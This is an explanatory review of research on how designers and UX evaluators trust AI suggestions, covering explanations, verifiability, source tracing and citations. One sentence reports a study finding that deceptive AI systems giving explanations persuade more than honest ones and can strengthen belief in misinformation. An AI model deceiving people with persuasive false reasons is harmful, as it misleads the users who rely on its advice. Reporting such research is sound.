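UX evaluators can learn faster how reliable an AI's suggestions are, because they can check them against a recording of someone using the product. In *It Became My Buddy, But I'm Not Afraid to Disagree*, Kuang, Jahangirzadeh Soure and colleagues (2026) followed 12 evaluators through five sessions over three weeks. The paper describes them as professionals, though four were graduate students who had completed UX internships. Each spent about six hours analysing 15 videos of people using a website, a phone app or a virtual reality headset.

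In every session, the evaluators analysed one video alone and one with each of two assistants, which they knew only as Version A and Version B. Both ran on GPT-4V, but the researchers had instructed one to act as a novice evaluator and the other as an experienced one. Suggestions appeared as the video played, and the evaluator could accept, edit or ignore them. Three of the researchers had analysed the videos to establish which problems were real.

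| | Weaker assistant | Better assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its suggestions that were real problems | 80% | 93% |
| Share of the real problems it suggested | 54% | 76% |
| Average suggestions per video | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Suggestions evaluators accepted | 56.0% | 66.5% |
| Suggestions evaluators ignored | 19.7% | 6.3% |

Evaluators rated the two assistants' expertise almost equally in session 1, but their ratings of the weaker assistant fell from session 2 onwards. Across both assistants, the share of suggestions they ignored doubled from 8.0% in session 1 to 16.2% in session 2, and was still 17.8% in session 4. The share they accepted did not change significantly over time.

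Trust dipped in session 2 and recovered in session 3. The dip was statistically significant but small, and the median rating stayed at 4 out of 5 throughout. One evaluator was impressed at first, became more critical after noticing mistakes, and later felt she knew what to expect. Others were sceptical at first and came to trust the assistants as they saw more correct suggestions.

The evaluators ignored 19.7% of the weaker assistant's suggestions and 6.3% of the better one's, close to the assistants' false alarm rates of 20% and 7%. Kuang and colleagues did not report acceptance separately for right and wrong suggestions, so it is unclear how often reliance was appropriate. The close match may reflect good judgement, but it could also occur if evaluators ignored some real problems and accepted some false ones.

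### Accepting suggestions without pausing

As the evaluators got used to the assistants, they checked less. In the first two sessions, some watched a video twice, to get an overview before writing or to check their notes afterwards. From session 3, some let the video run, hardly pausing, and accepted or edited each suggestion as it appeared. Eleven of the 12 did this at least once, and two-thirds were doing it by session 5. One evaluator sped up the video because she expected the better assistant to point out the right things. Another said she no longer double-checked that assistant's suggestions but always checked the weaker one's.

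It makes sense to spend less time checking an assistant that is right 93% of the time. The evaluators also recorded more problems per video with the better assistant than alone, an average of 8.2 compared with 5.5, although the higher figure would include any false alarms they accepted. But an assistant's track record stays useful only while someone keeps checking. If an update made the better assistant worse, an evaluator who no longer paused the video might take a long time to notice.

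### How expert the advice sounds

Kuang and colleagues' evaluators also responded to the quality of the writing. For one problem in a virtual reality game, the weaker assistant suggested adding a tutorial, although the game already had one that the player had failed to find. The better assistant recommended giving the tutorial button a larger size and more contrast, and supplied new wording. Evaluators found the better assistant's suggestions more specific, and Kuang and colleagues give this as a reason the evaluators accepted more of them.

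In this example, detail was a good sign because the specific advice reflected what was in the game. But the better assistant was also more accurate and found more problems, so the study can't show how much of the difference in acceptance came from detail. To find out, researchers would need to add an accurate assistant that writes briefly and an inaccurate one that writes at length.

Wrong advice can also be detailed. Both assistants presented every suggestion, including false alarms, as a problem, a cause and a redesign. One evaluator thought an assistant had mistaken a user's unfamiliarity with an app for a fault in the app, which she could judge because she had the video. A designer who is given an exact button size and colour for her checkout page can't check the advice this way if the assistant doesn't show what it came from.

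Fluent writing may also make people feel that they understand more than they do. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people used AI on logic problems and felt highly confident in their answers, right or wrong. The researchers suggested this effect as one possible reason. If they are right, polished advice could mislead a designer both by making the assistant seem more expert and by making her surer of her decision to accept it.

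## What changes when the AI gives its reasons

A reason sometimes gives a designer something to test, whereas polished wording can make advice sound expert without doing so. In the checkout example, the AI suggested moving the button because shoppers on a phone must scroll to reach it. Such a reason can raise the designer's trust in two ways.

When the AI gives a reason, a designer may check it. She opens the page on her phone, sees that the button is off the screen, and accepts the advice because the problem is real. Or she may accept the advice without opening the page, because the reason sounds sensible and she assumes that the assistant has examined the page properly.

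Designers might check the AI's reasons or go by the impression the reasons make, and either would lead them to accept correct advice. When the advice is wrong, designers who check should accept it less often than they would without reasons, because some of the reasons will turn out to be false, while designers who go by impression should accept it more often, because wrong advice comes with reasons too. A trust questionnaire can't show which is happening, since checking the reasons of a mostly reliable assistant would also raise trust. Researchers have to include wrong advice in the experiment and count how often designers accept it.

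### Explanations with no content

Researchers can isolate the effect of the impression an explanation makes by using one that contains no information, called a placebic explanation. An example is "Move the button higher, because our analysis shows that a higher position is better." The designer has nothing to check, so any rise in her trust must come from the mere presence of a reason.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several such experiments, whose results are mixed. In one, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave placebic explanations than when it gave none. In another, placebic explanations affected how trustworthy people found the system as much as real ones did. In a third, however, they raised trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. In a fourth, they made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators.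 An empty explanation can therefore raise trust in an AI, but doesn't always.

The same team had earlier asked crowd workers to learn chess puzzles from an AI assistant. Workers who received explanations they could act on did significantly better on tests than those who received placebic ones. The content of the explanations therefore mattered for learning, which is a different outcome from trust.

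### UX evaluators and a simulated AI

The closest controlled test on design professionals is by Fan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration for UX Evaluation*. They asked 24 UX evaluators to find usability problems in two videos with the help of an AI assistant. All had at least a year's experience, although 14 had no more than two. One video showed a person searching a science museum's website, and the other a person programming a coffee machine.

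Nine other evaluators had already analysed the videos, and two researchers merged their findings into a list of 28 real problems. Fan and colleagues simulated the AI by removing four problems from this list and adding five false ones, so about 83% of the assistant's suggestions were right. The assistant marked each suspected problem on a timeline under the video.

Half the evaluators also saw reasons for each suggestion. The reasons included the design guideline the product seemed to break, for example by using inconsistent words, and details of the user's behaviour, such as speaking speed, tone of voice and what the person said and did. Each evaluator analysed two videos, one with all the suggestions visible beforehand and the other with suggestions appearing as the video played.

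| | Beforehand, no reasons | Beforehand, with reasons | Live, no reasons | Live, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of real problems the evaluator found) | 44.8% | 56.0% | 58.9% | 47.5% |
| Precision (share of reported problems that were real) | 93.9% | 86.0% | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Right suggestions accepted | 52.6% | 55.4% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| False suggestions accepted | 3.0% | 21.7% | 19.7% | 19.7% |
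| Trust in the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.80 | 4.88 | 4.94 |
| Feeling of understanding it (1 to 7) | 4.64 | 5.90 | 4.82 | 5.77 |

When evaluators saw the AI's suggestions beforehand, they accepted slightly more of the right ones and many more of the wrong ones if the AI gave reasons. This is what we would expect if reasons work by impressing evaluators. But when the suggestions were live, reasons made almost no difference to how often evaluators accepted either kind.

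Few of these differences were statistically significant. Evaluators who saw no reasons found significantly more real problems when suggestions came live than when they came beforehand, but timing made no significant difference for those who saw reasons. The pattern for false suggestions was similar but less clear. Evaluators who saw no reasons accepted significantly more of them live than beforehand, but the overall test of whether reasons changed the effect of timing was not significant (p = 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold). Fan and colleagues did not report a direct test of 21.7% against 3.0%. They found no significant effect on precision or trust. Reasons made evaluators feel that they understood the assistant better, although that result was borderline (p = 0.05).

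The gap between 3.0% and 21.7% is also based on very few decisions. Technical breakdowns removed five of the 48 sessions, which left ten or eleven in each column, and each session contained only two or three false suggestions. The 3.0% figure corresponds to one accepted false suggestion, and the figures for the other three columns correspond to five or six each. If a few evaluators had decided differently, the pattern would have disappeared.

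With 12 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects. A moderate rise in trust could easily have gone undetected, so the ratings don't show that reasons have no effect on trust. In the interviews, nine of the 12 evaluators who saw no reasons from the AI mentioned a lack of trust, compared with three of the 12 who saw reasons. This suggests that reasons had some effect, but the interviewers asked open questions, and people may not have mentioned every doubt.

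Fan and colleagues conclude that explanations supported the evaluators better. They base this mainly on a comparison with the weakest version for finding problems, which showed suggestions beforehand without reasons. But evaluators found the most real problems with live suggestions and no reasons. The researchers also say their results did not suggest that overreliance was a serious problem, since evaluators rejected most false suggestions in every version. Even so, an evaluator who accepts a fifth of the false suggestions will report some nonexistent problems to the design team.

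The evaluators seem to have paid attention to the reasons. When suggestions came beforehand, evaluators who had reasons paused the video for an average of 21.7 seconds at a time, compared with 13.7 seconds for those without them. But an evaluator can study a reason and still be unable to test the conclusion. Slow, uncertain speech may mean that the user has run into a usability problem, or that they are just looking around the page. One evaluator rejected a suggestion because they judged that the user was doing a typical search.

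### What designers say about justification

Designers say they want an AI to give reasons for its recommendations. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CritiqueCrew*, interviewed designers, product managers and engineers before building an AI assistant for the design program Figma. "If the AI can justify its recommendations, that's what builds my trust," an interaction designer told them. Another designer cared more about reliability, and said an AI loses credibility as soon as it misunderstands a request or produces something irrelevant.

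The finished assistant, CritiqueCrew, comments on a draft from the perspectives of a UX designer, a product manager and an engineer. Each comment includes a rationale and a suggested fix. In the first of two experiments, 24 professional designers used it on one draft and SpecAI, an existing tool that lists problems, on another. Each draft contained about 16 planted problems. Designers rated their trust in CritiqueCrew at 3.76 out of 5 and in SpecAI at 2.89. They also fixed more problems with CritiqueCrew, an average of 9.58 compared with 7.96. Three experts who did not know which tool the designers had used preferred the designs revised with CritiqueCrew.

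These results favor the assistant but reveal little about the effect of giving reasons. CritiqueCrew also highlighted the faulty element, previewed the fix and answered questions, and any of these could have raised trust. The second experiment, with 24 other designers, compared the full version with one that had the same interface but gave feedback from a single general expert. The full version scored 2.93 for trust and the other scored 2.71. The full version had scored 3.76 in the first experiment, so trust ratings evidently depend heavily on the participants, the task and the comparison tool.

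Chen and colleagues did not measure how often designers accepted wrong advice. One designer complained that SpecAI's vague comments made him spend time working out whether a problem existed. CritiqueCrew's reasons may have saved him that time, but his comment doesn't show whether they helped him see the problem at once or persuaded him to stop checking.

In *Understanding How AI-Assisted Evaluation Influences Innovative Processes, Collaboration, and Creative Confidence* (Wang, Li and Zhu, 2026), 30 undergraduates in six design teams ranked their own ideas for services on space missions. Each team then submitted its ideas to ProSight, an AI that scores each idea on five criteria and gives short reasons based on a set of annotated examples. The teams discussed the feedback and ranked the ideas again.

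Trust in the AI rose from 3.44 to 3.58, but the change was not significant. The students' ratings of their teamwork fell from 4.40 to 3.78 and their creative confidence from 4.17 to 3.58, and both drops were significant. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing explanations in a limited time made it harder for the teams to coordinate. No group worked without ProSight or saw its scores without reasons, so tiredness or the extra round of ranking could also explain the drops.

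The AI's feedback seldom changed a team's final priorities. Students described it as credible, checked it against their intentions, and used it mostly to put into words concerns they already had. Designers at the advertising company that Ogawa and colleagues studied used an unexplained score to defend their choices to sales staff. The students could also quote the AI's reasons, but both groups used the AI more to justify decisions than to make them.

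The explanations people prefer can also differ from those that increase their trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation for a software agent's actions. A full explanation sets out the agent's reasoning, while a contrastive one states only why it chose one action over a particular alternative. People did not consistently prefer contrastive explanations, but these led to higher trust in an agent that deserved it. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. A designer may therefore trust a tool less when it gives its full reasoning, even if she asked for it.

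### When explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

Larger experiments on the general public have measured what the designer studies mostly left out. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,626 crowd workers to do three tasks. In two, the workers judged whether a beer or book review was positive or negative, and in the third they answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

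Earlier researchers had often found that explanations improved people's decisions, but their AI systems were much more accurate than the people, so accepting more advice was bound to help. Bansal and colleagues instead chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and stated confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument for the LSAT answer.

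Explanations produced no significant gain in accuracy on any task. With the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence and 88% when they saw its explanation. Explanations tended to improve accuracy when the AI was right and reduce it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the recommended answer there improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after seeing them. If so, people resisted the persuasive effect of an explanation when they could already tell that the answer was wrong.

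Participants still liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% said the AI's help was useful when it came with expert-written explanations that gave both sides whenever the AI was unsure, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for the book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of these tasks, yet a design team that chose between the two tools by asking people which was more helpful would have picked the one with explanations.

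Newer experiments show a similar imbalance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the small overall gain came from correct advice, which people accepted 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). An experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) found that explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect chatbot answers.

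Reasons can do more harm when a system is built to mislead. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) states its main finding in its title and adds that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation. Most design tools aren't built to deceive, but a language model can write an equally fluent argument for a mistaken recommendation.

### The effect depends on the task

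Three experiments on science and engineering students suggest that the same kind of explanation can help on one task and do nothing on another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, began with visual puzzles in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. Each of 27 students answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation.

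| | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence didn't rise. Adding the explanation made them more confident without further improving their accuracy. A designer in the same position would feel surer of her choice after reading the AI's reasons, even though they hadn't improved it.

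Cohen and colleagues then gave 80 other students LSAT questions, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who saw only its answer accepted 62.5% of its right answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With an explanation written by the language model, they accepted 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%.

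People accepted more of the right advice and caught more of the wrong advice, as would be expected if they were checking it. This contrasts with the LSAT results of Bansal and colleagues. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to assess the argument, and both the question and the explanation are in words. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate it back into shapes.

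However, the two tasks also used different AI models and different explanations, so Cohen and colleagues can't be sure that the task caused the difference. Only 20 students saw each type of support. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected. Arguments written by human experts brought accuracy to only 55.5%, so written reasons alone were not enough.

For design, these results suggest that a written reason may help more with some decisions than others. A designer can check a claim that two instructions on a checkout page contradict each other by comparing the sentences, but she has to look at the page again and judge for herself if the claim is that a layout lacks visual balance.

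### What the reader must be able to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) make the strongest case that explanations help, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people accept wrong advice they could have caught because they weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain, and often decide that checking isn't worth it. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

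In one experiment, 731 crowd workers had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommendation, and others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

On small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, it reduced overreliance. The researchers then gave other participants the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", but this didn't reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, because the list took too much effort to follow.

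The clearest explanation turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw it accepted a wrong answer, but there were only 15 of them. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer than when they earned one cent. A designer working to a deadline may have the opposite incentive, because checking takes time now and a bad recommendation may not cause trouble until after release.

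People may also be more willing to check an AI's claims when they already doubt it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI help with fact-checking, found that participants who trusted the AI more used its explanations slightly more often, while those who turned to the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one participant wrote. People who readily accept an AI's explanation may therefore be less likely to test it.

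Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that an accurate account of how the AI reached it is not enough. To test this, they sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed such a check. In all five comparisons where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation.

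The split is striking, but Fok and Weld made the classification themselves after the results were known, and another researcher might have classified some cases differently. The five successful comparisons also came from mazes and question-answering, where each answer is either right or wrong.

A maze is an unusually good case because finding the way out is slow but checking a proposed path is quick. A path that reaches the exit proves the answer right, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove it wrong, because another might reach the same exit.

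In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the AI explained its suggestions by citing the user's tone, words and actions. An evaluator could confirm that the user had raised her voice, but still had to decide whether this indicated a usability problem. Making that decision takes much of the same effort as analysing the video unaided, which may be why the explanations did not help evaluators reject false suggestions.

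Some design advice is easier to verify than other advice. If an assistant says that the text on a button has too little contrast with its background, the designer can measure the contrast and compare it with the minimum in published accessibility guidelines. But if the assistant says that shoppers will find a new layout more reassuring, she can't confirm this by examining the page. She would need evidence from shoppers, which a well-written reason doesn't provide.

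## What changes when a recommendation is traced to its source material

When an AI assistant recommends moving the checkout button, it can link the advice to recordings from the team's March test, which the designer can watch before she decides.

### How the tracing works

Tools of this kind commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and then writes an answer from them. For the checkout page, the process would have four steps:

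1. The tool splits the team's interviews, test transcripts and survey answers into short passages and stores them.
2. When the designer asks what to fix, it searches for the passages closest to her question.
3. A language model receives those passages along with the question and writes a recommendation.
4. The tool attaches each claim to a passage, so that she can click on "five of eight participants stopped scrolling" and see where it came from.

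Some tools search for shared words. Others turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the lists:

**Similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)**

Here *q* is the list for the question and *p* is the list for a passage. The result is close to 1 when the question and passage are about similar things. *UI Remix* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to find the ten app screenshots closest to a user's request. But a high score shows only that a passage is on the right topic. "The button was easy to find" and "the button was hard to find" would probably both score high, although they support opposite recommendations.

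### Where a trace can fail

The search may return the wrong source material. When Wang and colleagues tried 100 test requests, the top five results included a relevant screenshot for 88% of all requests, but for only 80% of requests for a single component, such as a button. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people used retrieved passages to check AI answers about documents. They often went back to keyword search when the passages weren't enough.

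The model may also find the right passage but misread it. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), one group of participants observed that a model reading short quotes can miss the context and give a plausible but shallow explanation. For example, a shopper who says "I gave up looking" may have been looking for the delivery date rather than the button.

A correct figure can mislead in the same way. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot's report that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile users in South Africa dropped out between the cart and the checkout. In the data, 67.3% of these visitors had put something in the cart and 36% had reached the checkout, so the 31.3% is a share of all these visitors. Of those who had put something in the cart, about 47% (31.3 / 67.3) dropped out. A designer who took 31.3% to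 be the dropout rate among visitors with something in the cart would underestimate the problem.

Finally, the tool may add the link after the model has reached its answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a correct citation, where the passage supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model relied on the passage. They call unfaithful citation post-rationalization.

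For example, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and supplied five passages. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article on Ledger was still available. Planting words this way changed the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. The models tested were small, and larger commercial ones may behave differently.

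A link can lead to good evidence even if the tool did not use that evidence to produce its recommendation. If the recordings show shoppers giving up before they reach the button, that is a reason to move the button. The greater risk is that the evidence is one-sided, because a tool that writes the advice first and then searches for supporting evidence may leave out the three participants who found the button easily.

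Some tools try to prevent this by restricting what the model can say. *PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes simulated customers that designers can interview. Before each reply, the system retrieves real customers' posts. It limits the reply to what those posts support, and declines to answer if it finds too little evidence. After the conversation, a summary links each claim to the posts. Fourteen professionals in UX research, product management, design and AI strategy gave feedback on the system. They appreciated the links, but worried that replies might go slightly beyond the evidence and that a post might express only one person's opinion. Truss did not test whether the replies were accurate.

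The value of a trace also depends on what it leads to. In *Personagram* (2026), designers could trace an AI's visual suggestions back to the lifestyle and preferences of a persona, a fictional customer who stands for a group of users. This let them confirm that the suggestions fitted the persona. But the personas were AI-generated, so the fit was no evidence that real customers would agree.

### TW-AI and its three checks

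The most direct test of this kind of support on UX professionals is the evaluation of TW-AI, the prototype that Yoon and colleagues built after their workshops and described in October 2025. It has three functions for checking an answer:

- **Source** looks for matching content in the company's own data, such as interviews and usability tests.
- **Double check** looks for similar content on the web. It highlights matches in blue, with links, and highlights statements in red if it finds nothing similar.
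- **Compare** shows how other AI systems answered the same question.

TW-AI then ranks the answers by their results on the three checks. All three checks run after the model has written its answer, so even a match in the company's data shows only that the answer agrees with the data, not that the model took it from there.

Twenty practitioners used existing tools to find a problem with Netflix's interface, look for evidence and choose one problem to work on. They had to use at least two of ChatGPT, Bard, Wrtn, Clova X and Bing AI. They then repeated the task with TW-AI.

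After each round, the designers rated the tools "good" (1), "okay" (0) or "needs improvement" (−1) on five criteria: whether the AI would help them work more efficiently, whether they understood when and how to use it, whether they felt in control, whether they were confident in its results, and whether they trusted its results. The five ratings were added to give a score between −5 and 5.

Twenty people gave five ratings each, or 100 per round. For the existing tools, "needs improvement" outnumbered "good" by two, a mean total of −0.1 per person. For TW-AI, "good" outnumbered "needs improvement" by 73, a mean total of 3.65. Confidence and trust in the results improved most. The total also includes efficiency, understanding and control, so it is broader than trust as defined here.

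Participants said in interviews that they particularly valued the source function because they considered company data more objective. Twelve said the prototype saved time, and several said its evidence would help them persuade colleagues. One participant said she trusted ordinary AI 30% and TW-AI 70%, and that designers would still have to do their own research for the rest.

Some of the trust came from the mere presence of the checks. One participant felt that existing tools "don't care whether the information is true or false", whereas TW-AI seemed to make an effort. Another trusted it more because it offered checks, which suggested a concern for reliable data. A tool could give that impression even if its checks were poor.

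The difference in scores is large, but the study's design makes it hard to say what caused it. All participants used the existing tools first, so they had already practised the task on the same app before trying TW-AI. They may also have guessed that the researchers hoped the new tool would do better.

The study also did not compare advice with and without sources, since some of the existing tools, including Bing AI, already cited them. TW-AI added three checks, a ranking and a new sequence of steps, any of which could have raised the score. Yoon and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because they considered 20 people too few. They also did not measure whether participants chose a more serious problem with TW-AI, so it is unclear whether the higher trust was deserved.

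### Examples with ratings and download counts

UI Remix, from January 2026, traces a design to existing apps instead of research data. The system generates a screen from a user's description. The user can then search about 900 screenshots from 196 popular apps, pick one and have the AI apply its colours, layout or buttons to the generated screen. Each example comes with the app's name, developer, rating and number of downloads.

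Wang and colleagues asked 24 people without expertise in mobile interface design to create a menu page for a burger restaurant and a news page. Each person used UI Remix for one page and a version without its examples for the other. They were more willing to use UI Remix for an app of their own, giving it an average rating of 6.08 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.88 for the version without examples.

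Seventeen participants looked at the information about where examples came from, and six said high ratings made them more inclined to trust or adopt a design. Seven said the information did not influence their decisions much. One participant gave both answers, which suggests that people found it hard to say what had influenced them.

The evidence on trust comes from these interviews, because the questionnaire had no question about it. The simpler version also lacked the examples, so the higher scores can't show what the ratings and download counts added. Wang and colleagues argue that such information is especially important for novices, who have little else to judge a design by. This is plausible, but the study included no professional designers for comparison.

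Popularity is weak evidence of a design's quality. A rating applies to the whole app, not to the screen or button a designer wants to copy. People may give a food delivery app five stars because it is cheap and fast, despite a confusing checkout. Downloads also depend on advertising and how well known the company is. A company with millions of users can afford to test its screens, which is some reason to copy them, but the download count doesn't show that it tested them.

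The rating also applies only to the original design, so when the AI puts a burger chain's button on a different menu, nobody has rated the result. Two design experts scored all 48 finished screens for appearance, layout and accuracy, and found no significant difference between the two versions. Participants may have felt more confident without producing better designs, although the short task and broad seven-point scale could have hidden small improvements.

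### PaperTrail lowers trust but not reliance

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, February 2026) reported the opposite result for trust. The researchers, from the University of Minnesota and NASA, tested a system that breaks an AI's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. The system shows which claims in the answer have support, which do not, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer left out.

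The 26 participants were NASA scientists and engineers, not designers. They edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface. The simpler interface had citations, and clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the original passage, so the experiment compared detailed tracing with ordinary tracing.

Average trust in the language model was 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail. The drop was statistically significant, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.44, which means a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. Reliance hardly changed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured it by how much of the AI's text participants kept:

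**Reliance = 1 − (word changes / words in the longer version)**

A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing. The average score was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, and the difference was not significant.

Lack of time is one likely reason that lower trust did not lead to more editing. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half mentioned the time limit. "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint," one wrote. Participants also found PaperTrail significantly harder to use, and some complained that it was cluttered.

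The reliance score could also have missed useful corrections. If a participant's only edit was to delete a false 15-word sentence from a 300-word draft, the score would still be about 0.95. Rewriting the whole draft in her own style would lower the score much more, even if she kept every error. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess the edited texts, so participants may have corrected more errors with PaperTrail without changing more words.

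It is also unclear whether the drop in trust was deserved. PaperTrail can mark a sound claim as unsupported if it fails to find the matching evidence, and users can't easily tell these mistaken warnings from real errors. It also shows omitted claims in red, even though a short answer has to leave some out. Participants may have lowered their trust because of real mistakes, mistaken warnings or harmless omissions.

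### Tracing a figure to the analysis behind it

In November 2026, Law and colleagues published two experiments that separated correct claims from incorrect ones. They had built a chatbot that analyses records of website visitors' activity. It stores each step of the analysis and its result in a table, and links every figure in its answer to an entry there. When the user points at a figure such as "31.3%", a panel shows which visitors the chatbot selected, what it counted and how it calculated the figure. These links are more dependable than searching for a similar passage after the answer is written, although the model can still pick the wrong entry or describe the right one badly.

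Each experiment had 90 online participants whose jobs involved data analysis. They rated the accuracy of ten statements about an online shop on a scale from −3 to 3. A third saw only the statements, a third also saw the code and its output, and a third saw the panel with the steps.

In the first experiment, the average rating was 0.93 without support, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the steps. Every statement was correct, so this result can't show whether people got better at telling correct statements from false ones.

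The second experiment included four false statements. One was that 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 came from email, when the figure was for all ages.

| Average rating (−3 to 3) | No support | Code | Analysis steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy of false statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Reliability of the chatbot overall | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

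Without support, people rated the false statements slightly higher than the correct ones. With the analysis steps, they rated the correct statements much higher, as appropriate reliance requires.

But in the second experiment, a simulated fact-checking tool helped this group find the errors. It showed false claims in red and highlighted the conflict in the panel, and its warnings were always right. Participants could have given the right ratings by following the colours, without understanding the analysis. The experiment therefore shows that people believe accurate warnings that come with evidence, but not that they can find an error by following a trace without these warnings.

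The group that saw code had no such warnings but still rated false statements significantly lower than the group without support. This is better evidence that people can use source material to judge a claim for themselves, especially as 16 of the 30 had little or no coding experience. However, the group's average rating for false statements was 0.03, about the middle of the scale, so on the whole they were unsure about these statements and did not reject them.

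Participants rated statements but did not have to act on them. A designer who doubts a figure about her checkout page might still use it in a presentation if she has nothing better.

### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation for these results is that trust depends on what the trace shows. Law and colleagues found both patterns with the same technique. When all the statements were correct, people who saw the analysis steps rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 2.60, compared with 1.10 for those without support. When four of the ten statements were false and marked in red, the ratings were 0.77 with the analysis steps and 1.37 without support, although that difference was not significant.

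TW-AI and UI Remix mostly gave people reasons for confidence. TW-AI could also mark statements in red, but it put the answers that passed most checks at the top. UI Remix drew its examples from popular apps. PaperTrail drew attention to gaps and unsupported claims, so this explanation would predict lower trust.

The baselines also differed. Practitioners compared TW-AI with chatbots that often gave them nothing to check, while the NASA researchers compared PaperTrail with an interface that already showed the original passages. Adding a link to a source may raise trust, and closer inspection may then lower it by exposing mistakes. None of these experiments tested both steps.

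The two groups of users were also rating different things. TW-AI's users rated a tool that included its own checks, while PaperTrail's users rated the language model whose answers the system was checking. Seeing a model's errors exposed could lead a designer to trust the checking tool more and the model less.

None of this explains why the NASA researchers relied on the text as much as before. To act on their doubts, they had to find the problem, read the source and rewrite the passage within about 20 minutes. Designers can be under similar time pressure. Those at the Japanese advertising company, for example, would have had little time to watch five test recordings before moving a button.

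## How a citation raises trust before anyone opens it

A designer who has no time to open a source may still trust a recommendation more because it cites one. For example, if an AI assistant's advice about a checkout button ends with a link to a published guideline, the link suggests that the advice has evidence behind it, regardless of what the link leads to.

Researchers have tested this idea on the general public, not on designers. Their participants mostly read answers to questions of fact or public policy, so the results may not apply to designers getting advice about a product, since designers have training and their own opinions of the page.

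### Numbers in brackets

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut each one to three sentences.

Each participant was randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. The citations were small numbers in brackets, and the web address appeared only when the participant hovered over one. For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search on the text of the answer. For others, they came from questions that earlier participants had asked, so an answer about knee pain might cite a page about car insurance.

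Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were statistically significant, but the difference between one and five was not. The increases are modest, at about a sixth of a standard deviation.

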